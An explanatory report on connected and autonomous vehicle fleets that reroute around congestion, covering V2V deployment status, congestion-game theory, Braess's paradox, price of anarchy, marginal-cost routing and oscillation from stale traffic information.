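# Self-organising fleets of connected vehicles that reroute around congestion: how they work and how they fail

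## How connected vehicles choose routes without a central controller

A self-organising fleet is a group of connected vehicles that each choose their own route. Together, these choices determine how traffic spreads over the road network, without a central controller. A connected vehicle is any vehicle that exchanges traffic information with other vehicles or with a server, whether a person or software drives it. If software drives it, it is also an autonomous vehicle (AV). The messages can travel over the mobile phone network or directly between vehicles by short-range radio, which engineers call vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication.

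A driver in a queue knows much less about its length than someone who left it two minutes ago or is driving past it in the opposite lane. Fekete, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Empowered by Wireless Communication*, compared drivers in traffic to passive particles moved by outside forces, and saw their inability to communicate and coordinate as a large part of the problem. They proposed that the cars themselves collect the data, recognise the jam and pass the information on.

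### One vehicle's decision loop

In most designs, a vehicle repeats the same short cycle while it is on the road.

Each vehicle first measures how long it takes to drive along a stretch of road. It finds its position by satellite and matches it to a digital map made up of short road segments. When it leaves a segment, it records how long the drive took. If it took two minutes to drive 500 metres, for example, its average speed was 15 km/h.

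Next the vehicle shares the result, usually with the time of measurement. A vehicle that works with a server sends the report there, while one that works by V2V broadcasts it to everyone within its short radio range, which is up to 800 metres in the system that Volkswagen builds into its cars. Other vehicles then have to relay the message, because drivers need to hear of a jam before the last turning that would let them avoid it, and that may be several kilometres back. In AutoCast, the protocol that Fekete and colleagues designed for this, cars also relay data they don't need themselves, and oncoming traffic can carry messages across a gap between two groups of cars. They added "hovering data clouds", which are records of a traffic jam that pass from car to car as vehicles enter and leave it, so that no particular car has to carry them.

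The vehicle then estimates travel times from the reports it has received. A simple method is to average the reports for each road segment, giving less weight to older ones, and to use the map's usual travel time for segments without reports. These estimates describe past traffic, but a vehicle that will reach a segment in ten minutes needs a forecast for that time. Some researchers therefore have vehicles announce their intended routes as well as their speeds, so that other vehicles can predict where a queue is about to form.

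Comparing routes is mostly a matter of adding up travel times. Suppose the direct road is 3 km long and traffic on it moves at 15 km/h, while a detour of 6 km moves at 40 km/h. The direct road takes 12 minutes and the detour takes 9. Standard path-search algorithms can make this comparison across a whole city without listing every possible route, and they can include tolls, fuel or a preference for quiet streets in the same score.

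The vehicle then chooses a route. The simplest rule is to take the one with the lowest estimated travel time, but a designer might also have the vehicle switch only if it saves at least two minutes, or pick at random with better odds for the faster route. The choice of rule can matter much more for a thousand cars than for one, because vehicles with the same data and the same rule will all turn off at the same junction, which is called herding.

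At the next junction, the vehicle uses new reports to recalculate its route. Its earlier choice has left the direct road slightly emptier and the detour slightly fuller, and its next speed report will affect the estimates used by the vehicles behind it. In some designs, instead of reporting its speed, the vehicle assigns the road a number that fades over time, called a "digital pheromone". This feedback makes a fleet behave differently from a single car with a good map.

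### Who holds the information and who decides

The same loop can run under quite different arrangements, and much of the available evidence comes from arrangements that are not self-organising.

Navigation apps collect information centrally but leave each driver to choose a route. Phones or cars report their movements to the company's server, which estimates travel times and suggests routes. Fekete and colleagues discussed an early, related approach called "floating car data", in which a centre tracks a sample of vehicles, such as Berlin's taxis, to estimate traffic conditions. They pointed out that it still depends on a central processor and does not let the cars coordinate with one another.

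The operator of a fleet, such as a company's robotaxis (AVs that carry paying passengers), can also choose routes centrally, because it knows where its vehicles are and can direct each one. It could send one vehicle on a longer route to benefit fifty others, a detour that the user of a navigation app would have no reason to accept.

Each vehicle in a self-organising fleet chooses its own route, using its own measurements and data it receives from other vehicles by vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. No central system pools this data, so two vehicles a kilometre apart may have different information about the same road.

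Fekete and colleagues used the computer scientists De Wolf and Holvoet's definition of self-organisation as a dynamic, adaptive process in which a system acquires and keeps its structure without outside control. They paired it with emergence, in which interactions between the parts produce large-scale patterns that the parts do not have individually. By these definitions, ordinary traffic already organises itself, and the patterns that emerge include traffic jams, so self-organisation does not guarantee a good result.

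In 2010 the main argument for doing without a central controller was scale. Fekete and colleagues expected a central system to need a prohibitive amount of computing as vehicles were added, while a car that deals only with its neighbours has about the same amount of work however large the city is. That argument is much weaker now that navigation companies process traffic reports from whole countries on their servers. Two other arguments have held up better. V2V works where there is no mobile reception, and it avoids a single point of failure for all the vehicles. Robotaxis have stopped in groups when something they all relied on failed. A fleet without a central controller can still share a weakness, though, if every vehicle runs the same software.

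### User equilibrium and system optimum

Even if every vehicle knows the travel time on every road, traffic may still be slower than it needs to be. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic illustration in 1920, using only two roads.

Suppose 1,000 drivers want to get from A to B. One road is wide but slow and always takes 1 minute. The other is fast but narrow, and takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it takes 0.3 minutes with 300 drivers and 1 minute with all 1,000. Because the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, drivers who care only about their own time have no reason to take the wide road. They all end up on the narrow road and take 1 minute each, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes.

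This outcome is a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs. Traffic engineers have used the concept since the 1950s, and their models commonly assume that real traffic settles close to this equilibrium.

Now let x drivers take the narrow road and the rest the wide one. The total travel time, in driver-minutes, is

T(x) = x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1

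which is smallest at x = 500. The 500 drivers on the narrow road then take half a minute each, which makes 250 driver-minutes, and the 500 on the wide road take a minute each, which makes 500. The total is 750, a quarter less than before. The distribution with the lowest total travel time is the system optimum. Nobody is worse off in it than at the equilibrium, and half the drivers save thirty seconds.

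This split does not last if drivers choose freely. Any driver on the wide road can cut her trip from 1 minute to about 0.501 by moving to the narrow one, and if enough drivers do so, the saving disappears. Drivers who switch ignore an externality, a harm that a choice does to other people and that the person choosing does not bear. Each extra car on the narrow road delays every car already there by a thousandth of a minute. With 500 cars on the road, the delays add up to half a minute, though no single driver will notice their share. This total extra time that one vehicle imposes on all the others is its marginal cost.

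So better information alone will not close the gap. The drivers in Pigou's example already know everything about the two roads, and V2V messages about current speeds would at best help real vehicles find the equilibrium sooner. Getting from 1,000 driver-minutes to 750 requires a further change, such as a toll, an operator's instruction, or a different rule in the software. The software rule would work without a central controller. If every vehicle added the delay it causes other drivers to its own travel time, the narrow road would score x/1000 + x/1000, which equals the wide road's 1 minute at x = 500, and the vehicles would settle at the optimum. But owners would have to accept cars that sometimes take the slower road even when a faster one is available, and an owner who switched the rule off would have a shorter trip.

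Pigou's example is also static. Drivers choose once, and their choices immediately determine the travel times. Real vehicles set off one after another and act on reports that are some minutes old, so it is an open question whether they reach an equilibrium.

### What is in service in late 2026

Vehicles with V2V radios are on the road in large numbers, at least in Europe. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* announced that the company had produced more than two million cars for the European market with its system, Car2X. CARIAD, the group's software company, raised the count to 2.3 million in *It starts with a signal* (2025). The number taking part is lower, because the driver must first activate Car2X in the car's menu. Car2X displays dashboard warnings about breakdowns, roadworks or the end of a queue, and with an optional assistance system the car can slow down before the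 queue comes into view. Drivers might well leave the motorway after such a warning, but they make that decision and choose another road themselves.

The United States is at an earlier stage. American officials mostly speak of vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), which covers V2V as well as messages to and from traffic lights, roadside units and pedestrians' phones. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) published a national deployment plan in August 2024, but the plan went on hold in 2025 after the change of administration, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an industry association of carmakers and telecoms companies. In May 2026, USDOT's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future* (2026) still described widespread V2X as a goal. The department is funding three sites, in Arizona, Texas and Utah, through a $60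 million programme. The Texas and Utah sites held tests in July and August 2026 to show that their systems were ready. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* lists the functions they demonstrated, which were green lights for emergency vehicles, warnings to drivers about to run a red light, and protection for pedestrians and cyclists, but not rerouting.

In an older American pilot, Wyoming fitted about 320 lorries, patrol vehicles and snowploughs with V2X equipment for Interstate 80, a freight route with severe winters. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) reports that around 56% of drivers either slowed down or exited after an alert about a work zone. The figure combines the two responses, so we can't tell how many drivers changed their route.

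China has built the most roadside equipment. *China C-V2X* (2026), by the technology analysis firm TechInsights, reports full coverage in 20 cities and more than 11,000 roadside units, but fewer than 30 mass-produced vehicle models that can use them. It puts the penetration rate, the share of vehicles that have the technology, at around 4% in 2025. The firm expects about 25% by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements. Traffic behaviour depends on the share among all vehicles on the road, which is normally lower than the share among new ones. Chinese planners call their approach "vehicle-road-cloud integration". It gives roadside units and central servers a large role, so even a full rollout would not necessarily produce a self-organising fleet.

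On a road with 20 vehicles per kilometre, a V2V radio that reaches 800 metres ahead and behind has roughly 32 other vehicles within range. If 4% of vehicles can receive its messages, there would be only one or two receivers in range on average, and a chain of relays several kilometres long would keep breaking. At 25% there would be about eight, making it much easier to pass news back to the last turning where vehicles can still avoid the congestion.

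Incompatible radios reduce the effective share further. Volkswagen's cars use a variant of Wi-Fi, while the United States and China have chosen a cellular standard, and cars using one cannot read messages from cars using the other. Europe has yet to settle how the two should coexist, and 5GAA complains of a lack of harmonised progress on direct V2X. India may move faster. Telangana Today's *Centre proposes phased rollout of V2V communication systems in vehicles from 2027* (2026) reported that a draft rule of August 2026 would make V2V compulsory in the major categories of vehicle from October 2028, though the rule's stated purpose is again road safety.

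As far as these accounts show, no city has vehicles that reroute using V2V communication alone. A small trial could be missing from all of them, but a deployment large enough to change a city's traffic would be hard to overlook.

### The kinds of evidence

A direct test of a self-organising fleet would require thousands of vehicles on public roads that choose their routes from V2V messages, and a way to compare the same city with and without them. No such fleet is available to study, so researchers have used several indirect methods.

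Mathematicians can prove what happens when drivers each choose their own fastest route, including effects such as Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer. These proofs are exact, but they assume idealised drivers and roads. Simulation is the only method so far that combines thousands of vehicles, local messages and local choices, but the researcher has to write the rules for how drivers behave and how well the radios work. Laboratory experiments use real people, who choose between routes on a screen, but in far smaller groups and on much simpler networks than a city's.

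Evidence from real streets comes mainly from centralised systems. Studies of navigation apps cover real drivers in real congestion, but a company's server gives those drivers more complete and uniform information than a car could gather from nearby cars. Incidents in robotaxi fleets show how autonomous vehicles fail together, but these are accidents rather than experiments, and each fleet belongs to a single operator that can instruct all its vehicles. Security researchers have fed false traffic data to apps and broken into individual vehicles. Their tests show that an attacker can get a false report into a system, but not how far it would spread through a fleet in which every car relays the reports it receives.

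## Theory of where selfish rerouting settles

If drivers switch to faster routes one at a time, they eventually stop switching, even though each switch changes travel times for other drivers. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved this in 1973 using a model called the congestion game, which is now a standard tool for studying route choice.

### Why the switching stops

A congestion game has a finite number of drivers and a set of road segments. Each driver picks a route made up of segments and wants to minimise her own travel time. The time on a segment depends only on how many drivers use it.

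Rosenthal's proof relies on a single number for the whole network, called the potential. For each segment, add up the time it would take with one car on it, with two cars, and so on up to the number it actually carries. The potential is the sum over all segments:

Φ = Σₑ [dₑ(1) + dₑ(2) + … + dₑ(nₑ)]

Here nₑ is the number of cars on segment e, and dₑ(k) is the time the segment takes with k cars. A driver who leaves segment e when it has n cars removes its last term, dₑ(n), which is the time she was spending there. On the segment she joins, she adds a term equal to the time she will now spend. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as her travel time, and every switch that saves her time lowers it. Drivers can be assigned to routes in only a finite number of ways, so the potential can't keep falling. Once no switch can lower it, no driver can save time by switching, and the assignment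 is a user equilibrium.

Suppose four drivers can choose between a road whose travel time is 2 minutes times the number of cars on it and a road that always takes 5 minutes. If all four start on the first road, each takes 8 minutes, and the potential is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20. One driver moves to the other road and saves 3 minutes, which lowers the potential to 2 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 17. A second driver then moves and saves 1 minute, which lowers it to 16. The two who remain take 4 minutes each, and a driver who returned would take 6 instead of 5, so no one gains by switching.

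The four drivers now spend 18 minutes in total. If one more left the first road, her trip would take a minute longer, but the one driver still on that road would save two minutes, cutting the total to 17. No selfish driver makes this move, because it would raise the potential to 17. Selfish switching minimises the potential rather than total travel time.

This works without anyone calculating the potential. Each driver needs to know only her own travel time and what it would be on other routes, so the result suits vehicles that decide locally. It assumes that this information is correct and current, that vehicles don't all switch at once, and that every vehicle adds the same delay. If lorries slow a road more than cars do, some networks have no stable assignment of vehicles to routes, although one always exists if delay rises linearly with traffic.

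Mathematicians usually model the traffic of thousands of cars as a fluid in which each car is negligible. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) cites a 1950s result that such traffic always has an equilibrium if delays are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. There may be several equilibria, but they all have the same total travel time.

### Braess's paradox

The potential and the total travel time are different, so a change to the network can lower one and raise the other. Dietrich Braess found the best-known case in 1968, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*.

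In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes each. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, and each driver takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to use it goes Start–A–B–End and needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow, until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads and each takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either of the old routes would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The potential has fallen from about 220,000 driver-minutes to 160,000, while the total travel time has risen from 260,000 to 320,000.

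Whether the link does harm depends on how many people are driving. With fewer than 3,000 drivers, it shortens everyone's trip. Between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, it slows everyone down. Above 9,000, the narrow roads are so congested that nobody gains by using the link. A fleet therefore couldn't just mark the link as a bad road on its map, because it would still save drivers time at noon even if it slowed them down at rush hour.

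Traffic has improved in several cities after a road closed. In Seoul, traffic sped up when the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. In Stuttgart, traffic didn't improve after investment in new roads until the city closed a section of newly built road. These cases fit Braess's paradox but don't prove it, since some people stop making a trip when a road closes, which also reduces congestion.

### How much selfish routing can cost

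Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. This holds for any road network and any pattern of trips. Pigou's two roads reach this limit, with 1,000 driver-minutes at equilibrium and 750 at the optimum. In the Braess network above, the ratio is about 1.24. Its optimum sends 500 drivers over the new link, and the average trip takes just under 65 minutes.

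The ratio of the two totals is known as the price of anarchy, and it grows when delays rise more steeply. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, calculated the worst case for delays that follow a power of the traffic volume. It is 1.626 for quadratic curves and 1.896 for cubic ones. For curves of degree p the formula is

1 / [1 − p · (p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)]

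The title refers to his finding that complicated networks are no worse than simple ones, because two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst case.

Traffic engineers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, in which delay can rise with the fourth power of traffic. At p = 4 the worst case is about 2.15. Pigou's example shows the effect of this steepness if the time on the narrow road changes from x/1000 to (x/1000)⁴. Selfish drivers still all take that road and spend a minute each. If 331 of them moved to the wide road, the other 669 would need only 0.2 minutes each, and the total would fall from 1,000 driver-minutes to 465.

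No single limit on the ratio covers every possible delay curve, because the ratio keeps rising as the curves get steeper. But Roughgarden and Tardos found that, for all such curves, the total travel time at equilibrium is never more than an optimal router would achieve with twice as much traffic on the same roads. On a network close to its capacity, this guarantee could still allow very slow travel.

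### When more information makes drivers slower

An app that shows drivers a shortcut they didn't know about has much the same effect as building one. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models groups of drivers who know different parts of the network and take the fastest route they know. An informational Braess paradox occurs when one group learns of additional roads, the other groups learn nothing new, and the first group's trips become longer.

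In one of their examples there are two groups, which we can call commuters and locals. Converted to minutes and thousands of cars, and with names for the roads, the network looks like this:

| Road | Minutes with x thousand cars | Who knows it at first |
|---|---|---|
| North road, from the start to the town centre | 5x | Locals |
| South road, from the start to the town centre | 7.5 + 10x | Commuters |
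| Bridge, from the town centre to the end | 13.3x | Commuters |
| Tunnel, from the town centre to the end | 20 | Locals |
| Bypass, from the start to the end | 10x | Both |

There are 3,250 commuters and 1,000 locals. At first, 750 commuters take the south road and the bridge, and the other 2,500 take the bypass. All the locals use the north road and the tunnel. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

Then the commuters find out about the north road, which takes 5 minutes when the south road takes 15. Those who drive through the centre switch to it, and others leave the bypass to join them, until 1,500 commuters are using the north road and the bridge. This slows the north road so much that all the locals take the bypass. Everyone now takes 27.5 minutes, including the commuters, who know more than they did before. Going back to the south road wouldn't help them, because the bridge is now too congested.

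For traffic with a single origin and destination, Acemoglu and colleagues worked out exactly which networks are safe from the paradox. The basic safe network is one in which every route has at least one road that no other route uses. Joining such networks end to end keeps them safe. On any other network, the paradox occurs for some delay curves and some distribution of knowledge among drivers. Few real road networks meet the condition for safety. A weaker condition, that no two routes ever use the same road in opposite directions, is enough to rule out the original Braess paradox. It also makes a network safe from the paradox discussed here if only one group lacks information and that group then learns about every road.

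The theorem shows that the paradox is possible on most networks, but not how often real delays would produce it. It also concerns which roads drivers know about, rather than how accurately they know current traffic. Still, the setting is close to that of a self-organising fleet, where vehicles receive different reports depending on which others are in radio range. A car that adds a side street to its possible routes only after receiving a V2V message about it is in the same position as the commuters.

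### Autonomous vehicles that add capacity

Autonomous vehicles (AVs) can follow the car in front more closely than human drivers can, so they could fit more traffic onto the same road. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, cite estimates of up to three times the capacity if all vehicles are autonomous and connected. They ask what happens to total delay when AVs replace some ordinary cars and every vehicle is still routed selfishly.

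In their model, an AV takes up a fraction of the capacity that an ordinary car does. If that fraction is the same on every road and all drivers share one origin and destination, more AVs never increase total delay. The proof treats each AV as a fraction of an ordinary car. If an AV counts as half a car, for example, 1,000 vehicles of which 40% are autonomous cause the same congestion as 800 ordinary ones. Reducing traffic between the same two points never makes trips longer.

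The guarantee fails if some roads gain more capacity than others. Suppose the link from A to B in the Braess network is narrow and takes 2 minutes for every 100 cars on it. At equilibrium, 1,000 drivers use the link and everyone's trip takes 70 minutes. If AVs replace all the cars and double the capacity of the link alone, about 1,670 vehicles use it, which adds traffic to the narrow roads at either end. Everyone's trip then takes a little over 73 minutes. Mehr and Horowitz show that total delay can rise even if every road gains some capacity, as long as the gains are unequal.

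Total travel time can also rise if AVs are more common among some travellers than others. In another of Mehr and Horowitz's examples, 1,700 drivers go from A to B, 9,000 from B to C, and 2,000 from A to C, either directly or through B. Suppose that only the first group buys AVs, each of which takes up a quarter of the capacity of an ordinary car. Their trips shorten from 18 minutes to 9.5. More of the A-to-C drivers then go through B, and A-to-C trips shorten from 109 minutes to just under 105. But the extra traffic from B to C delays the 9,000 drivers there by more than 4 minutes each, and total travel time rises by 1.4%. Mehr and Horowitz note that this could happen if AVs first spread in a wealthy neighbourhood.

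They also showed that if AVs save the same share of capacity on every road and delay rises linearly with traffic, total delay with AVs is at most 4/3 of what it was without them, whatever the mix of trips. The results apply to any selfishly routed AVs that drive closer together, whether they get their traffic data from a server or from one another.

### Charging for the delay to others

If a road takes ℓ(x) minutes with x vehicles on it, one more vehicle slows each of them by ℓ′(x), so its marginal cost, the delay it causes to others, is x · ℓ′(x). Roughgarden and Tardos use the same term for the total the vehicle adds, including its own travel time:

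ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

This sum is the rate at which total travel time on the road, x · ℓ(x), grows with traffic. At the system optimum it must be equal on all the routes in use between two places, and no lower on any unused one. Otherwise, moving a few cars to the route with the lower sum would reduce the total. Selfish drivers equalise travel times in the same way. If each road carries a toll worth x · ℓ′(x) minutes, the sum becomes each driver's travel time plus toll, and selfish choices lead to the optimum. This works as long as each extra car adds at least as much to the total as the one before, which is true of the usual delay curves.

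If every driver pays a toll for the delay she causes, the potential also equals the total travel time, so each selfish switch reduces both. In the example with four drivers, a second car on the first road raises the total time there from 2 minutes to 8, because it takes 4 minutes itself and delays the first car by 2. With a toll worth 2 minutes, the first road is equivalent to 6 minutes for the second driver, so she prefers the other road, which takes 5. Three drivers then use that road and one uses the first, for the best possible total of 17 minutes.

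Drivers may not feel any better off with the optimal toll, which on Pigou's narrow road is worth half a minute. The 500 drivers who stay on that road save half a minute of driving but pay a toll worth the same amount. The drivers on the wide road still take a minute. The toll revenue equals the value of all 250 driver-minutes saved, so the public benefits only if the authority returns that money or spends it well.

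A fleet can avoid the payment by adding the marginal cost to each road's score in its software, or by using it as the reward from which vehicles learn their routes. Speed reports don't include the marginal cost, but a car can calculate it locally with the Bureau of Public Roads formula. When the formula uses the fourth power, a car delays others by a total of four times as much as congestion delays it. A car that takes 2 minutes longer than it would on an empty road would therefore add 8 minutes to that road's score. This is an approximation, because real queues don't follow the formula exactly.

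Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, estimated how much time such routing could save in five metropolitan areas. They inferred morning trips from at least three weeks of mobile phone records per city and combined them with road maps from OpenStreetMap. Then they calculated the average trip at user equilibrium and at the system optimum:

| City | Equilibrium (minutes) | Optimum (minutes) | Saving (minutes) | Saving as a share of congestion delay |
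|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 34.7 | 32.1 | 2.6 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 33.6 | 31.0 | 2.6 | 21% |
| Boston | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 30.4 | 28.3 | 2.1 | 27% |
| Porto | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.1 | 28% |

The equilibrium times are only 5 to 8% above the optimum, far below the theoretical worst cases. Çolak and colleagues concede that most drivers wouldn't notice the difference, which is smaller than the normal variation from weather or traffic lights. But at the optimum, tens of thousands of vehicles would save around 10 minutes, while a smaller number of drivers would have longer trips.

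They also modelled drivers who give only partial weight to the delay they cause others. In a small test network, a weight of 10% achieved about 40% of the possible saving. The five cities showed a similar pattern, with the largest gains at low weights. This is encouraging for a fleet whose owners would accept only short detours, but the calculation applied the same weight to every driver in the city. The savings are also estimates from a static model, which generally overestimated travel times compared with an online map service. The researchers suggest that real traffic may lie between equilibrium and optimum, which would leave less to gain.

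### A fleet that minimises its own total time

A real fleet would share the road with cars that don't cooperate. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 cars on Pigou's two roads belong to a fleet that minimises its own cars' total travel time. The other 600 drivers choose selfishly, so they all take the narrow road.

If the fleet sends s cars down the wide road, the narrow one carries 1,000 − s cars, and the fleet's total time is

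s · 1 + (400 − s) · (1000 − s)/1000

which is smallest at s = 200. Half the fleet takes the wide road and needs 1 minute. The other half shares the narrow road with the outsiders, and that trip now takes 0.8 minutes. The fleet's cars average 0.9 minutes. Before, everyone took 1 minute, so the fleet has made its own cars faster on average and has helped the outsiders twice as much.

The same calculation works for other sizes, and the best choice is always to send half the fleet down the wide road.

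| Fleet's share of cars | Fleet average (minutes) | Outsiders' average (minutes) | Total (driver-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.975 | 0.95 | 952.5 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 840 |
| 70% | 0.825 | 0.65 | 772.5 |
| 100% | 0.75 | – | 750 |

With 40% of traffic, the fleet achieves 64% of the possible saving without any toll, even though its routing ignores the travel times of vehicles outside it. Results can be worse on other networks. If all traffic belongs to several fleets that each minimise their own total travel time, and delays rise linearly with traffic, the worst case is 1.5 times the optimum, compared with 4/3 when every car chooses for itself.

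The larger the fleet, the more its members could gain by leaving. When the fleet is 40% of traffic, a car that leaves and always takes the narrow road cuts its average trip from 0.9 minutes to about 0.8. Taking turns on the wide road would share the slower trips fairly but wouldn't remove this advantage. If members keep leaving for this gain, the fleet shrinks until almost everyone's trip takes 1 minute again.

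A robotaxi company that owns its cars can send half of them down the wide road, though its passengers may notice that a rival's cars arrive sooner. A self-organising fleet of private cars could do the same only if each owner kept choosing to stay in it, even though leaving would make her own trips faster.

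## Theory of herding and oscillation when information is late

Rosenthal's proof that drivers eventually stop switching assumes that they move one at a time and know the current travel times. Connected vehicles often decide at the same time, using information that is always somewhat old. A car can report a road's travel time only after leaving that road, so if a queue takes 30 minutes, the newest report comes from a car that joined it half an hour ago. An equilibrium still exists, but traffic may swing around it without settling.

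### Yesterday's faster road

Suppose two roads lead from A to B, and each takes 10 + 20x minutes when it carries a share x of the traffic. If drivers split evenly, every trip takes 20 minutes. This split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum.

Now suppose a share φ of the vehicles is connected, and all of them take the road that was faster the day before. The other drivers split evenly. The road the connected vehicles choose then carries (1 + φ)/2 of the traffic and takes 20 + 10φ minutes, while the other road takes 20 − 10φ. The next day, the connected vehicles all switch to the other road and make it the slower one.

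The connected vehicles therefore take 20 + 10φ minutes every day. The unconnected drivers are on the slow road half the time, so they average 20 minutes. The average over all vehicles is 20 + 10φ² minutes.

| Connected share | Connected vehicles (minutes) | Unconnected vehicles (minutes) | All vehicles (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 30% | 23 | 20 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |
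| 100% | 30 | – | 30 |

Drivers who follow the information do worse than those who have none. When 10% of vehicles are connected, the average trip is only six seconds longer than at equilibrium, so a city might not notice the problem until connected vehicles were common.

### How strongly drivers can respond

The connected vehicles in this example all react to even the smallest difference in travel time. Suppose instead that every driver has the information, but each driver on the slower road switches with a probability of k times the difference in minutes. With k = 0.02 and a difference of 4 minutes, 8% of these drivers would switch.

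If the slower road carries a share ½ + e of the traffic, it takes 40e minutes longer than the other, so a fraction 40ke of its drivers leave. Near balance the road carries about half of all traffic, which means that a share of about 20ke moves. The imbalance in the next round is

e′ ≈ e − 20ke = (1 − 20k) · e

The swings die out only if k is below 0.1. At k = 0.02 the imbalance shrinks by 40% each round, and at k = 0.05 it almost disappears in one round. Between 0.05 and 0.1 the busier road alternates each round, but the swings get smaller, while above 0.1 they grow. With 1,000 cars and k = 0.12, a split of 520 to 480 becomes 470 to 530 and then 546 to 454. By the sixth round all 1,000 cars are on the same road, and from then on they all change roads every round.

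If the information is one round older, drivers respond to the previous imbalance instead of the current one:

e(n+1) ≈ e(n) − 20k · e(n−1)

Drivers now keep leaving a road for a round after it has emptied, and the limit on k falls by half, to 0.05. Another round of delay lowers it to about 0.03. The limit also falls when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. If each road took 10 + 40x minutes, every limit would be half as high.

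More traffic on the same roads also makes delays steeper. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) modelled drivers who become more likely to choose a route after it has been fast and less likely after it has been slow. On two roads with linear delays, rising demand first makes traffic alternate between two patterns, then cycle through four, and so on. If the equilibrium split between the roads is unequal, traffic becomes chaotic once demand is high enough, and a tiny difference in one day's traffic makes later days unpredictable.

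Even then, the average flow on each road over time is exactly the equilibrium flow. In the first example, too, each road carries half the traffic over any two days, but never on a single day. Traffic counts averaged over several weeks could therefore look normal while drivers were losing time every morning.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the result to a wider family of learning rules. It also describes networks in which some starting points lead to equilibrium and others to chaos. The argument depends on drivers reacting more sharply as delays grow. Frustrated people might plausibly do this, but a designer could program vehicles to react less sharply instead.

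### Convergence with stale information

The general results on old information come from computer science, where routing data packets poses the same problem as routing cars. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) models a network with a bulletin board that lists the delay on every link. The board is updated only periodically, so it is out of date between updates. Drivers reconsider their routes at random moments, using the delays posted at the time.

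Fischer and Vöcking proved that if drivers always switch to the better route, traffic can oscillate however often the board is updated. Suppose each driver on the two equal roads reconsiders every 10 minutes on average, and the board is updated every 5 minutes. Between updates, everyone who reconsiders moves to the same road, even after it has become the slower one. Traffic ends up swinging between a 62–38 split and a 38–62 split, with a difference of almost 5 minutes at each peak. With updates every minute, traffic still swings, but less, with peaks of 52.5–47.5 and a difference of 1 minute.

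Traffic does reach equilibrium if updates are frequent enough and drivers switch only with a probability that depends on how much time they would save, as in the rule with k. Fischer's design rule in *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (2007) is that, for any finite time between updates, traffic converges if the switching rate is low enough. The permitted rate is inversely proportional to both the time between updates and the steepest slope of the delay curves.

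The result carries over fairly well to vehicles that coordinate locally, because drivers in the model make their own decisions and only the information is centralised. With V2V, reports reach different cars at different ages. Fischer and Vöcking measure the difficulty by the maximum possible age, so the slowest chain of relays would determine how cautiously vehicles must reroute. Cars with different information are also less likely to switch routes all at once, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

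Their model leaves out the time that real roads take to fill and empty. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) includes this time in a model of two equal roads and finds a critical delay. Swings in traffic between the roads fade if the information is newer than this, but if it is older they grow until one road receives more cars than it can release and jams. Drivers then crowd onto the other road, which jams too, even though the two roads together had enough capacity for all the traffic.

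The critical delay depends heavily on how sharply drivers respond to differences in travel time. Suppose an empty road takes 10 minutes and traffic arrives at 85% of the maximum rate. In Krall and colleagues' main setting, 73% of drivers would choose a road that is 10 minutes faster, and their equations then give a critical delay of about 55 minutes. If 95% would choose it, the critical delay falls to about 12 minutes. Human indifference to small savings therefore helps protect the roads, and a fleet of cars that always take the fastest route would lose that protection.

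### Oscillation with current information

Traffic can oscillate even if every driver knows the current travel times. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled drivers who follow live data and reconsider their route at every junction. The share of cars turning onto a road grows as long as that road offers a faster trip than the alternatives. But queues take time to build and clear, so each decision affects travel times only after a delay.

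They proved that an equilibrium exists whenever traffic enters the network at a rate below its capacity. They also proved that this equilibrium is "marginally stable", meaning that traffic that starts close to the equilibrium stays close but doesn't necessarily return to it.

The clearest case is a pair of congested roads. Let r be the share of arriving cars that take the first road, z the number of cars by which the second road's queue exceeds the first's, and λ the rate at which cars arrive. Each road releases cars at its maximum rate however long its queue is, so in suitable units

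dz/dt = λ(1 − 2r)

dr/dt = r(1 − r) · z

If the first road has the shorter queue, r rises. It keeps rising until the queues are equal, but by then most arriving cars are taking the first road, so its queue becomes the longer one. Then the same thing happens in reverse. The quantity

U = z²/2 − λ · ln[r(1 − r)]

stays constant throughout (the paper's own formula has one sign wrong). The swings therefore neither grow nor fade, like those of a pendulum without friction.

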